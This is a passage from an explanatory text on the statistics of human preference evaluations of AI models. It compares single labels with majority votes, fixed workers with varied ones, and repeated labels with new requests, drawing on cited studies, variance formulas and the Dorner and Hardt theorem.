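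### More training examples or more labels

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they pay people to label training data. With a fixed budget, they can label many examples once or fewer examples several times. But results on training data are only indirect evidence about comparing models, because label errors have different effects in the two cases. A wrong training label can teach the model a wrong pattern, and the effect depends on the model and the training method. In a comparison, random errors only move the win rate closer to one half, and labeling enough additional requests can make up for them.

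In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used a budget of 12,000 labels to train models either on 12,000 examples with one label each or on 4,000 examples with the majority vote of three labels. They tested three models of different sizes on four tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering. Single labels gave better results every time. The average scores for detecting offensive language were 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes, and those for judging how two sentences relate were 58.7 and 56.9.

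Clean labels helped when they did not reduce the number of examples. With 12,000 examples and the best available label for each, the scores rose to 82.0 and 59.6. Those labels would have cost far more than the budget allowed, so Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. They labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and used it to find the 1,000 labels most likely to be wrong. They then used the remaining 2,000 labels to get two more opinions on each of those examples. The best version of this method averaged 81.6 and 59.1, slightly better than single labels, although single labels still gave the largest model a better score on offensive language.

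Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, also favour single labels, but only when workers are accurate enough and new examples cost almost nothing. Their method trains a model on the single labels and checks how often each worker agrees with the model's predictions. Workers who click at random agree less often, so the method gives their labels less weight. This identifies bad workers without overlapping labels if each worker labels enough examples and the model learns the task well. A comparison of two models usually has no such model to check workers against.

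Repeated labels worked better when the labels were very unreliable. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, replaced a set share of the labels on images of handwritten digits with random wrong ones. Each repeated label counted against the budget as much as a new example. The more errors they added, the more the network gained from majority votes, and at very high error rates it learned nothing from single labels.

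The researchers found a similar trade-off when they trained a network to predict which of two poker hands was more likely to win. To label an example, they dealt the remaining cards at random and recorded the winner, so the weaker hand sometimes won by luck. With only a few deals per example, the network improved faster at first but usually ended up less accurate, while too many deals wasted the budget.

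### When workers make the same mistake

The formula for majority accuracy assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If one worker misses a word because they are tired, the next will probably still see it. But if the instructions are ambiguous, many workers may misread them in the same way, and adding workers will only repeat the error. In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) describe one very accurate worker and two inaccurate ones who tend to agree. The majority vote usually matches the two inaccurate workers, because every vote has the same weight.

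A small change to the earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose that on one request in five, something misleads every worker into giving the same wrong answer. On the others, each worker is right 87.5% of the time, independently. A single worker is still right 70% of the time overall, but voting helps much less:

| Workers per request | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes on one request in five |
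|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.787 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.795 |

When workers share mistakes in this way, the accuracy of a majority vote can never exceed 80%, however many workers vote. Going from three workers to seven raises accuracy by nine percentage points if mistakes are independent, but by only three points if they are shared.

A majority vote can make errors more frequent when most workers share a bias. If the shorter of two answers to a request is better, but 60% of workers choose the longer one just because it is longer, a single worker is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of seven is wrong 71% of the time. High agreement does not rule out a shared bias, since workers with the same bias will agree with each other.

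People from different backgrounds can also differ as groups in what they prefer. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairwise comparisons in which two people from each group labelled every item. The two groups' majority labels often differed on individual items, although this had little effect on a ranking of only six models. Part of the difference may be chance, because the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items and two people cannot break a tie. But where the groups do have different preferences, adding more crowdworkers would only measure crowdworkers' preferences more precisely.

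Finding mistakes that workers share requires information from outside the vote, such as test questions with known answers or labels from a different group of people. Better task design can prevent some of these mistakes, as when Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paired sentences of similar length. Evaluators who use one random worker per request need the same precautions, because a bias that most workers share shifts their win rate too.

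## The case for one worker who labels everything

An evaluator who uses a fixed worker needs to find only one good person. That person can be an expert, and the evaluator can explain the task at length, check the first answers and clear up misunderstandings before the real labelling starts. Doing this for hundreds of crowdworkers who each label a few requests would cost far more than the labels themselves. One person should also apply much the same standard from the first request to the last.

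### Expertise and consistency

The choice of annotator can matter more than the instructions. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared groups of annotators who marked errors in machine translations. Annotators from an existing public evaluation spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. Better-qualified annotators who followed nearly the same procedure spent 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. A highly qualified group using the researchers' own procedure spent 6.31 minutes and marked 4.66. These counts suggest that the first group missed many errors, though they do not show how many of the marks were correct.

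Skill also reduces the number of labels needed. In the simulation by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues, doubling a worker's capability doubles the margin, so an expert twice as capable as the crowd would need a quarter as many labels. If the expert took eleven times as long per label, as in the translation study, total working time would still nearly triple.

People are less consistent than the argument for a single standard assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers and later repeated 75 of the comparisons. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of cases, or 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some may have switched to that rather than to the other answer. Using more requests can make up for such changes of mind, as it can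 for other random errors.

Lasting differences between people are a bigger problem, and training does not remove them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that professional translation raters differed in severity, with average scores that deviated from the group mean by up to 20% for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English. Severity hardly matters in a forced choice, because the same person judges both outputs, but differences in priorities do. One English-to-German rater marked fewer accuracy errors than the others but more cases of awkward style. Such a rater might favour a fluent but inaccurate model that the others would reject.

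### Why the simulation found no difference

In Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues' simulation, a fixed worker needed almost exactly as many labels as random workers did, because of how the simulated workers differ. If the average difficulty is $\mu$, a worker with capability $c$ prefers model A, the stronger one, on a share $(c\mu+1)/2$ of the requests. Capabilities ran from 0.8 to 1, so in the hardest comparison these shares ranged only from 0.525 to 0.531. Even a worker with no capability would pick A half the time, so no simulated worker can favour the weaker model in the long run.

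Under the planning formula, the number of labels needed from a worker of capability $c$ is proportional to $1/c^2$. This factor averages 1.25 over capabilities between 0.8 and 1, compared with 1.235 for a crowd whose average capability is 0.9. A fixed worker should therefore need about 1% more labels than the crowd. In the simulation, a fixed worker needed between 0.8% and 1.8% more.

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues point out that using many workers limits the damage one biased worker can do, but their simulation could not show the size of that benefit.

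### Workers who prefer the weaker model

A worker's *personal win rate* is the probability that the worker prefers model A on a random request. Suppose personal win rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A win rate of 0.5 is then 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so about 11.5% of workers prefer model B overall, even though the population as a whole prefers A.

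If the evaluator picks one of these workers, labelling more requests only makes the wrong verdict more likely. The decision rule doesn't prevent this, because an error tolerance of 0.001 limits the chance of misreading the worker's preferences, not the chance that the worker disagrees with everyone else.

The variance of A's observed share shows why. If $w$ workers divide $n$ requests equally and label each request once, the variance is

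$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \frac{\tau^2}{w} + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the personal win rates, here 0.05, and $v$ is the average variance of a single label from a given worker, here about 0.244. More requests shrink only the second term. With a fixed worker, $w$ is 1 and the first term stays at 0.0025 however large $n$ becomes. With a new worker for every request, $w$ equals $n$ and both terms shrink together.

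The table gives the approximate chance that the weaker model is ahead after a given number of labels.

| Labels | Fixed worker | Ten workers with equal shares | A new worker for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

In this example, one person's labels, however many there are, are never more informative about the population's preference than about 99 labels from 99 different people. For a margin of 0.06 and an error tolerance of 0.001, the planning formula requires about 960 labels, each from a different person. An evaluator who wants to train the workers could instead have 50 people label about 24 requests each, which would give the same precision with roughly 1,180 labels in total.

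The risk of choosing a worker who prefers the weaker model depends on how large the margin between the models is relative to the variation in workers' tastes. With the same standard deviation, about 1.4% of workers would prefer the weaker model if the stronger model's average win rate were 0.61, and about 27% would if it were 0.53. Having one worker label everything is therefore fairly safe for confirming a large improvement but unsafe for choosing between closely matched models.

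Medical researchers face the same choice when they test imaging methods by having several doctors read the same scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains that an analysis can treat the readers as fixed, but the results then apply only to those readers. To generalize to other readers, it recommends using at least four, and preferably more. Adding scans does not make up for having too few readers. In an example in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the number of cases halves the error variance but leaves the variance between readers unchanged.

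### How much real people differ

The standard deviation of 0.05 is only an assumption, and for questions of taste it may be too low. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each judged the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories. In every pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before it answers and the other from a model without that training. The readers had to choose one story from each pair. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of the pairs, and another in 80%.

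Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. If all seven readers had shared the same underlying preference, their personal win rates over 60 judgements each would have a standard deviation of only about 0.06. With this noise removed, the variation the researchers estimated for overall preference corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 to 0.18. Seven readers are too few for a precise figure, but even the lower end of that range is more than twice the value assumed above.

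Whether the study has a winner depends on these differences. With GPT-5 at its automatic reasoning setting, the readers chose its stories over GPT-4o's 60% of the time. When the researchers resampled the story pairs but kept the same readers, GPT-5 was ahead in 99.9% of the resamples. When they also allowed for variation between readers, the 95% interval for its win rate ran from 43.4% to 77.5%. The estimated spread in readers' preferences implies that roughly a quarter of similar people would prefer GPT-4o's stories overall. An evaluator who hired only one person from that quarter could collect thousands of labels and confidently choose GPT-4o.

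Differences like these can come from something as simple as the number of emojis in an answer. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three fluent Bangla speakers rate how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. One speaker's ratings rose by about a third of a point on the five-point scale for each additional emoji, while another's did not rise. Dropping one speaker at a time changed the top model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last depending on which speaker was dropped.

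Sadab and Sakhawat then calculated that three annotators could not produce a ranking that met the usual standard of reliability, however many sentences they rated, but that 27 annotators could do so with the same 290 sentences. The annotators rated single outputs, so some of the variation might disappear if they had to choose between two outputs, but a preference for more emojis would remain.

The same limit appears when the fixed judge is a language model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a single AI judge fell short of that standard on all four sets of test questions, however many questions the researchers assumed. On three of the four sets, two judges with 30 questions were more reliable than one judge with any number of questions.

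### When a few professionals do most of the work

Giving most of the work to a few people does not always make an evaluation less stable. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* also tested this on translation ratings. Seven translators rated German versions of 181 English documents, and six rated Chinese versions. The versions came from 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese, counting one human translation in each language. The translators marked errors, and a formula turned these into a score that gave severe errors more weight. Three translators rated every version of a given document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by using subsets of the ratings.

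The researchers call their measure of repeatability the *stable ranking probability*. A repeat study passes if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study keeps the same order, even if the difference is no longer significant. Because a single reversal is enough to fail, the measure is sensitive to systems of similar quality.

One of the largest gains came from having the same translator score every system's version of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning versions freely. The translators saw one version at a time, so under free assignment a system could score higher because a lenient translator happened to rate more of its work. In a forced choice, each worker already sees both models' outputs side by side, whether the workers are random or fixed, so the result does not favour either design.

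The findings on workload are more relevant, and they differ by language. The German rankings were more stable when all translators did equal shares, while the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few translators did nearly all the work. The researchers attribute the difference to how the translators disagreed. The Chinese translators largely agreed on the overall ranking of the systems, so it mattered little who did the work, as long as each translator rated enough documents for disagreements about single documents to average out. The German translators agreed more on single documents but less on the overall ranking, so the choice of translator had more effect.

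The Chinese result is the best evidence for relying on very few people, but it does not support relying on only one. Each half of the Chinese documents had its own three translators, so even the study that divided the work most unevenly needed at least two people. For German, the minimum was three. The researchers also warn that a stable ranking may still be wrong. If the translators shared a bias, repeating the study with any of them would probably reproduce it.

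The researchers corrected for harshness by subtracting each translator's average score and dividing by the spread of that translator's scores. This made studies with uneven workloads more stable in both languages, but for German they were still less stable than studies with equal workloads. The researchers recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

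Single ratings did better than double ratings on half as many documents in simulations that drew new documents for every study. If the documents had stayed the same, two double-rated studies would have shared twice as many identical ratings, which would have made double rating look better than it was. The result supports rating more documents, but it does not show that one person should rate them all.

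### How many people are enough

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* simulated raters who keep their habits from one item to the next. It also measured the effect using 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. The comments came in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. The researchers simulated evaluations in two ways, either drawing raters separately for each comment or drawing whole batches and keeping the same raters throughout each batch.

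Each simulation compared a model that matched the human ratings with a copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered. When raters were drawn separately, 500 labels were enough to detect the difference on several measures, including accuracy and the number of wins. When raters were kept together, those measures required 2,500 labels, and some others required 1,000 instead of 500.

The researchers tried only a few budgets, with none between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase on the first group of measures could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. That is still surprisingly large for batches of only 20. If workers' personal win rates had a standard deviation of 0.05, giving each worker 20 requests instead of one would raise the variance by only about 19%. Raters probably differ much more about toxicity, and the comments within a batch may have resembled one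 another.

More people can help even when the total number of judgements stays the same. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated evaluations with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, varying the number of annotators from three to 75. Evaluations with only a few annotators were much less likely to detect a real difference. *How Many Participants?* found a similar pattern for reaction times, in simulations based on a large experiment on recognizing spoken words. Dividing a fixed number of trials among about 30 people instead of 10 greatly improved the chance of detecting nearly every effect.

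Ranking several models can require still larger groups of raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, using more than 120,000 pairwise comparisons from 1,915 screened and trained native speakers. Each rater was supposed to judge 150 sentences, but the total works out to only about 63 comparisons per person. Getting nearly the same ranking as the full group, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, took about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five.

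Even 100 raters were not enough to separate systems with close scores. The confidence intervals averaged about 21 points wide, while the second and third systems were only five points apart in the full results. The raters were also spread over ten languages, and each additional rater brought more comparisons, so the figure of 100 to 200 is not a minimum for comparing two models in one language. It does show that a pool of trained people can be large.

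AI companies can use such pools for routine tests too. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports that an average of about 65 annotators contributed to each pairwise evaluation of 800 samples. If each sample got one judgement, each person judged about 12. A pool of this size keeps most of the benefit of varied workers, and the company can still train them.

### When one person's opinion is the goal

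A fixed worker is the right choice if the evaluator wants to know which model suits that worker, such as a novelist choosing a writing assistant. The general population's win rate doesn't matter in that case. If the novelist's win rate is 0.6, the planning formula gives about 345 labels at 0.999 confidence, and the novelist has to provide all of them.

Individual preferences are hard to measure with little data. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The correlation between personal rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with one common rating method and only 0.04 with another. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. But the users had entered only 59 different prompts on average, and their votes covered about 20 models, so much of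 the disagreement is probably due to chance.

Theory also gives a reason to ask the same person more than once. A single label shows which output someone prefers but not how strongly. If six of ten users find A a little better and the other four find B far better, A may win most comparisons even though B is worth more to the average user. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to recover the average value by having each user repeat the same comparison, since a user with a weak preference will switch sides more often.

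They prove that the number of repeats needs to grow only slowly, with the logarithm of one over the smallest difference in average value. Their method still needs a large sample of users, so it supports asking each person several times but doesn't support relying on one person. Public voting sites rarely collect such data. In the January 2024 Arena dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

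### How long one person would need

One worker could finish the ten hours of labelling for the hardest simulated comparison in two days, but longer outputs take much more time to label. The seven story readers took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. At that speed, the comparison's roughly 4,500 labels would take about 390 hours, or nearly 50 eight-hour days.

The worker's standards may also slip over such a long job. In a survey after the story study, three of the seven readers reported fatigue, although each had judged only 60 pairs and had a week to do it. One of the three thought the fatigue had affected their answers, and the other two said "maybe". If fifty trained readers split the 390 hours, each would work just under eight hours, and no single reader's taste would decide the result.

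## Whether another vote is worth more than another request

An evaluator can collect one more label on a request that workers have already judged or on a new one. These options are simplest to compare if every worker has the same chance of preferring model A on every request.

### What a vote buys near a tie

Suppose each worker has a 51% chance of preferring A, a margin of 0.01. In a majority vote of three, one worker's label changes the result only if the other two disagree, which happens about half the time. Raising one worker's chance from 50% to 51% therefore raises the majority's chance by about half a percentage point. All three workers have the higher chance, so the majority prefers A about 51.5% of the time, a margin of 0.015.

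For any odd number of workers $m$, the margin near a tie grows by a factor of $m$ times the probability that the other $m-1$ workers split evenly:

$$g_m = m \binom{m-1}{(m-1)/2} \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}.$$

With five workers, the other four split evenly with probability 3/8, so the factor is 5 × 3/8 = 1.875. With seven, the probability is 5/16 and the factor is about 2.19.

The number of requests needed falls with the square of the margin, so a majority of three needs $1/1.5^2$, or 44%, as many requests as one random worker. But each request uses three labels, so the total number of labels rises by a third. The table applies the planning formula to a win rate of 0.51 and an error tolerance of 0.001.

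| Workers per request | Margin multiplied by | Requests needed | Labels needed | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34,540 | 34,540 | – |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15,350 | 46,060 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.875 | 9,830 | 49,150 | 42% |
| 7 | 2.19 | 7,220 | 50,570 | 46% |

As the vote grows, the number of labels needed levels off at $\pi/2$ times the number for one random worker per item, or 57% more, because the factor $g_m$ approaches $\sqrt{2m/\pi}$.

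These percentages apply near a tie, where voting helps most. When workers prefer A 70% of the time, a majority of three multiplies the margin by 1.42 instead of 1.5, and under the planning formula it takes 49% more labels than one worker per request. The increase is usually larger when requests differ from one another. In the simulation by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues, where the weaker model had the better output on some requests, a majority of five used more than twice as many labels as one random worker per request.

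When all requests are alike, a majority vote loses information only because it ignores whether the vote was three to nothing or two to one. If the evaluator counted all three labels separately, three labels on one request would be as informative as one label on each of three requests.

Stopping a vote once its result is certain saves some of the extra labels. When the models are nearly tied, asking two workers, and a third only if they disagree, uses 2.5 labels per request on average and gets the same factor of 1.5 as a full majority of three. Dividing 2.5 by 1.5², or 2.25, gives 1.11, so this design needs 11% more labels than one random worker. Stopping larger votes early reduces the extra labels from 42% to 17% with five workers and from 46% to 21% with seven.

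### Averaging the labels instead

An evaluator can keep the information that a majority vote discards by recording the share of workers who preferred A on each request and averaging those shares over all requests. Whether repeated labels are then worthwhile depends on where the variation comes from.

Suppose workers prefer A 71% of the time on half the requests and 41% of the time on the other half. A's win rate is then 0.56. The variance *between* requests, $b$, is the variance of those two probabilities, $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The variance *within* requests, $w$, comes from workers disagreeing about the same pair. If workers prefer A with probability $p$ on a request, a single label has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging this over the two kinds of request gives $w \approx 0.224$.

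With $n$ requests and $m$ labels on each, the variance of the estimated win rate is

$$\frac{b + w/m}{n}.$$

More labels per request reduce only the second term. If the evaluator instead spends the same $nm$ labels on $nm$ different requests, the variance is

$$\frac{b + w}{nm}.$$

The first expression minus the second is $b(m-1)/(nm)$, which is never negative. Single labels on new requests are therefore at least as precise as repeated labels, and equally precise only if $b$ is zero. With 300 labels in the example, the standard error is 0.0287 for 300 requests with one label each and 0.0312 for 100 requests with three each. An evaluator who averages three labels per request would need 18% more labels to match the precision of single labels. By the planning formula, an evaluator who takes a majority vote of three would need 63% more.

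Statisticians know this result from surveys that sample in two stages, such as choosing hospitals and then patients within each hospital. Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, gives the ratio of the two variances, called the *design effect*, as

$$1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{b}{b+w}.$$

Labels on the same request tend to be similar, so ten labels on one request are less informative about how two models compare than one label on each of ten requests. In the same way, ten patients from one hospital are less informative about a country than ten patients from ten hospitals, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results.

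For two-choice labels, $\rho$ is the same as Fleiss' kappa, apart from small-sample effects. Two workers disagree about a request with probability $2w$, and by chance alone they would disagree with probability $2(b+w)$. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the first probability to the second, or $b/(b+w)$. An evaluator can therefore use kappa to estimate how much less a repeated label contributes than a label on a new request.

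In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues collected ten labels on each of 500 pairs, 5,000 in all. In the easy comparison, where kappa was 0.69, the design effect is 7.2, so for estimating the win rate those 5,000 labels were worth only about 690 labels on different pairs. In the two runs of the hard comparison, they were worth about 1,460 and 1,130.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which a language model answers questions, so the repeats are new answers from the model rather than new opinions from people. In Miller's example, scores are yes-or-no and the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $b$ is 1/12 and $w$ is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce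 it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it by a half, and multiplying it by six would reduce it by five sixths.

Comparing two models on the same items reduces the variance between items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of the difference between two models' scores into the same two parts. If the same questions are hard for both models, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. When the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores gives half the variance that two separate sets of questions would give. Zouhar and colleagues also recommend testing models on the same items as far as possible. A pairwise request gets the same reduction whenever both outputs answer the same prompt.

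### Averages need a different test

Under the decision rule that Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues used, an evaluator who averaged three labels per request would need about as many requests as with single labels, and so three times as many labels. The rule's allowance depends only on the number of requests, because the average of three labels still lies between 0 and 1. Averaging also leaves the expected share for A unchanged, so it does not widen the margin as voting does.

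The evaluator benefits from averaging only if the test accounts for the smaller variance. Miller recommends averaging the scores on each question and then calculating the standard error across those averages. The same method works for requests.

Counting every label as an independent observation would make the result look too certain. With ten labels per request and a kappa of 0.38, the true standard error is about 2.1 times the one calculated this way. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the similarity of questions about the same passage made the standard error about three times as large.

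### A theorem for comparing classifiers

The variance formula shows that single labels are better when an evaluator averages the labels, and the factor $g_m$ shows that they are also better than majority votes near a tie. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a more general result about majority votes when the models are binary classifiers, which answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

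Two classifiers answer the same test items. One is right with probability $p$ and the other with the slightly higher probability $p + \epsilon$. The evaluator does not know the right answers and must pay workers for labels, each of which is right with probability $q > 1/2$. With a budget of $k$ labels, the evaluator can collect $m$ labels on each of $k/m$ items, use the majority answers as the answer key, and pick the classifier that matches the key more often. Dorner and Hardt asked which $m$ gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

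An item's *gap indicator*, $G$, is 1 if only the better classifier matches the key, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both give the same answer. The better classifier wins if the sum of $G$ over all items is positive, so items on which the classifiers agree have no effect on the result, however many labels they receive. If the classifiers and workers make their mistakes independently, the average of $G$ is $(2q-1)\epsilon$, where $q$ is the probability that the key is right on an item and $\epsilon$ is the difference in accuracy between the classifiers. For classifiers that are 75% and 85% accurate and workers who are right 75% of the time, the average is 0.05 with single labels. A majority of three workers is right 84.4% of the time, which raises the average to 0.069.

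Hoeffding's inequality gives a first comparison. It limits the chance that the better classifier fails to win to $e^{-nE[G]^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $E[G]$ is the average of $G$. Voting divides $n$ by $m$, so it gives a lower limit only if it multiplies the average by more than $\sqrt{m}$. With three workers, it multiplies the average by

$$\frac{2M_3(q) - 1}{2q - 1} = 1 + 2q(1-q),$$

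where $M_3(q)$ is the accuracy of the majority. This factor is at most 1.5, and $\sqrt{3}$ is about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt show that larger votes fall short too.

This is not yet a proof, because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper limit on the chance of failure. A lower limit for single labels doesn't guarantee a lower chance, since one limit may be much further from the truth than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore turned to Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of failure shrinks as the number of items grows. If $G$ is 1 with probability $x$, −1 with probability $y$ and 0 with probability $z$, the chance of failure is at most

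$$\left(2\sqrt{xy} + z\right)^n,$$

and for large $n$ no smaller base would work. In the example, the base is 0.9961 with single labels and 0.9926 with a majority of three. A budget of 1,500 labels pays for 1,500 items in the first case and 500 in the second:

| Chance that the better classifier fails to win | One label on each of 1,500 items | Majority of three on 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's upper limit | 15% | 31% |
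| Cramér's upper limit | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Estimate by normal approximation | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Dorner and Hardt prove that single labels give the faster rate for every size of vote and every accuracy. They start with workers who only guess. Voting cannot improve guesses, so an evaluator who labels $m$ times as many items gets $m$ times the rate. They then show that single labels still give the faster rate as the workers become more accurate.

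Single labels can be only slightly better than majority votes. For classifiers that are 80% and 81% accurate and workers who are right 80% of the time, a normal approximation gives 1,500 single labels about a 65% chance of identifying the better classifier. Using the same number of labels for 500 majority votes of three gives about a 61% chance. The theorem shows which design is better in such a case, but neither design identifies the better classifier reliably.

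### Small budgets and exceptions

The theorem holds for sufficiently large budgets but does not give one size that is always large enough. In an example with classifiers that are 70% and 80% accurate and workers who are right 75% of the time, Cramér's rates are enough to show that single labels are better from about 1,800 labels. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels are better for every budget.

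They tested the conjecture on nearly five billion combinations of settings, covering majority votes of three and eleven workers, 1 to 1,001 items, and accuracies between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.01. For each combination, they calculated the chance of picking the better classifier with and without voting. Where their assumptions held, voting gave the higher chance only when both chances were almost exactly 1 and differed by about one part in a trillion. They attribute these differences to rounding errors. The search is strong evidence for small budgets, although it left out votes of five, seven and nine workers.

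The theorem assumes that workers are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. Otherwise, single labels can favour the worse classifier. The theorem does not require the classifiers' mistakes to be independent of each other or of the workers' mistakes.

Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 12% of the items, which workers label correctly 70% of the time, and the worse one alone is right on 8%, which workers label correctly 95% of the time. With single labels, the worse classifier leads by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and a larger test set makes the wrong verdict more likely. A majority of five brings the two about level, and a majority of seven puts the better classifier ahead by about one point. This could happen if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its labelling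 errors. Even so, single labels did better in two thirds of the searched combinations that broke this assumption.

When items differ in difficulty, a majority vote is less accurate than the workers' average accuracy would suggest. The theorem's second assumption is that this loss of accuracy is not concentrated on items that only the worse classifier gets right. Wrong labels on those items count in the better classifier's favour, so a concentration there could help it.

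Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for evaluators who want to know exactly how accurate a classifier is, because errors in the answer key lower the scores of good classifiers, as they do for good AI judges. If single labels are right 75% of the time, classifiers that are 85% and 75% accurate will score only 67.5% and 62.5%. These scores are in the right order but too low.

The theorem does not literally cover a direct choice between two outputs. It requires both classifiers to be right at least half the time, and the better one to be right on at least half of the items that the worse one gets right. A direct choice can be treated as a contest between a classifier that always answers "A" and another that always answers "B", but this pair fails both requirements. The classifier for the weaker model is right less than half the time, and because the two never agree, the better one is wrong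 on every item that the worse one gets right.

The Hoeffding comparison does carry over if workers are equally good at spotting the better output on every request. Voting then multiplies the margin by the same factor as in the classifier problem, at most 1.5 for three workers. The theorem therefore supports using one random worker per request, but the direct evidence for pairwise comparisons still comes from the arithmetic near a tie and the experiments by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues.

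### Simulations that favour more raters

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) seem to recommend the opposite. They warn that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. Their advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), based on the patterns of disagreement in real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. One simulated model answered exactly as the human raters did, and the other gave answers with added noise. The researchers varied the total number of responses from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500.

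The best number of responses per item depended on the score. When the score was accuracy, or how often a model's most common answer matched the raters' most common answer, one or two responses per item gave the clearest result on four of the five sets of ratings. With a budget of 2,500 responses and the toxicity ratings, the better model scored higher in 86% of runs with one response per item, 70% with five and 65% with ten. Pandita and colleagues explain that taking the most common of several answers also makes the noisier model more accurate, which narrows the gap between the models. Collecting more responses per item on a fixed budget also leaves fewer items, which makes the scores less stable.

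Other scores measured how closely a model reproduced the whole range of human answers. For one such score, the best number of responses per item was between 40 and 240. A single response cannot show that 70% of people find a comment toxic and 30% do not. That is a good reason to ask many people about each item, unless the evaluator only needs to know which of two outputs people prefer more often.

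Results are mixed on whether to collect more items or more responses per item when the score counts the items on which each model came closer to the human answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that more items were better for this score, and explains that small changes in the ratings often leave the winner of an item unchanged. In later simulations by Pandita and colleagues, one response per item was best on two sets of ratings, but 20, 60 and 80 were best on the other three. In both studies, more responses also showed more fully how each model answered, which a second label on one fixed pair of outputs cannot do.

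### When a new request costs money

All the comparisons so far count only labels, as if new requests were free. Suppose instead that each new request costs $r$ and each label costs $l$. An evaluation with $n$ requests and $m$ labels on each then costs $n(r + ml)$. If the evaluator averages the labels, the variance is $(b + w/m)/n$. Multiplying the two removes $n$ and gives the cost of reaching a fixed precision, up to a constant:

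$$(r + ml)\left(b + \frac{w}{m}\right) = rb + lw + mlb + \frac{rw}{m}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. The first of them grows with every extra label, and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where $lb = rw/m^2$, which gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{w}{b} \times \frac{r}{l}}.$$

Snijders gives the same formula for hospitals and patients and credits the method to a 1977 textbook by the statistician William Cochran. The best number of labels per request does not depend on the total budget, so an evaluator with more money should spend it on more requests rather than more labels for each one.

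In the earlier example, $b$ is 0.0225 and $w$ is 0.224. If a new request costs as much as a label, the formula gives the square root of 9.96, or about 3.2 labels per request. Since the number must be whole, the evaluator should compare the costs on either side:

| Labels averaged per request | Cost of the same precision, compared with one label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 80% |
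| 5 | 82% |
| 7 | 88% |
| 10 | 100% |

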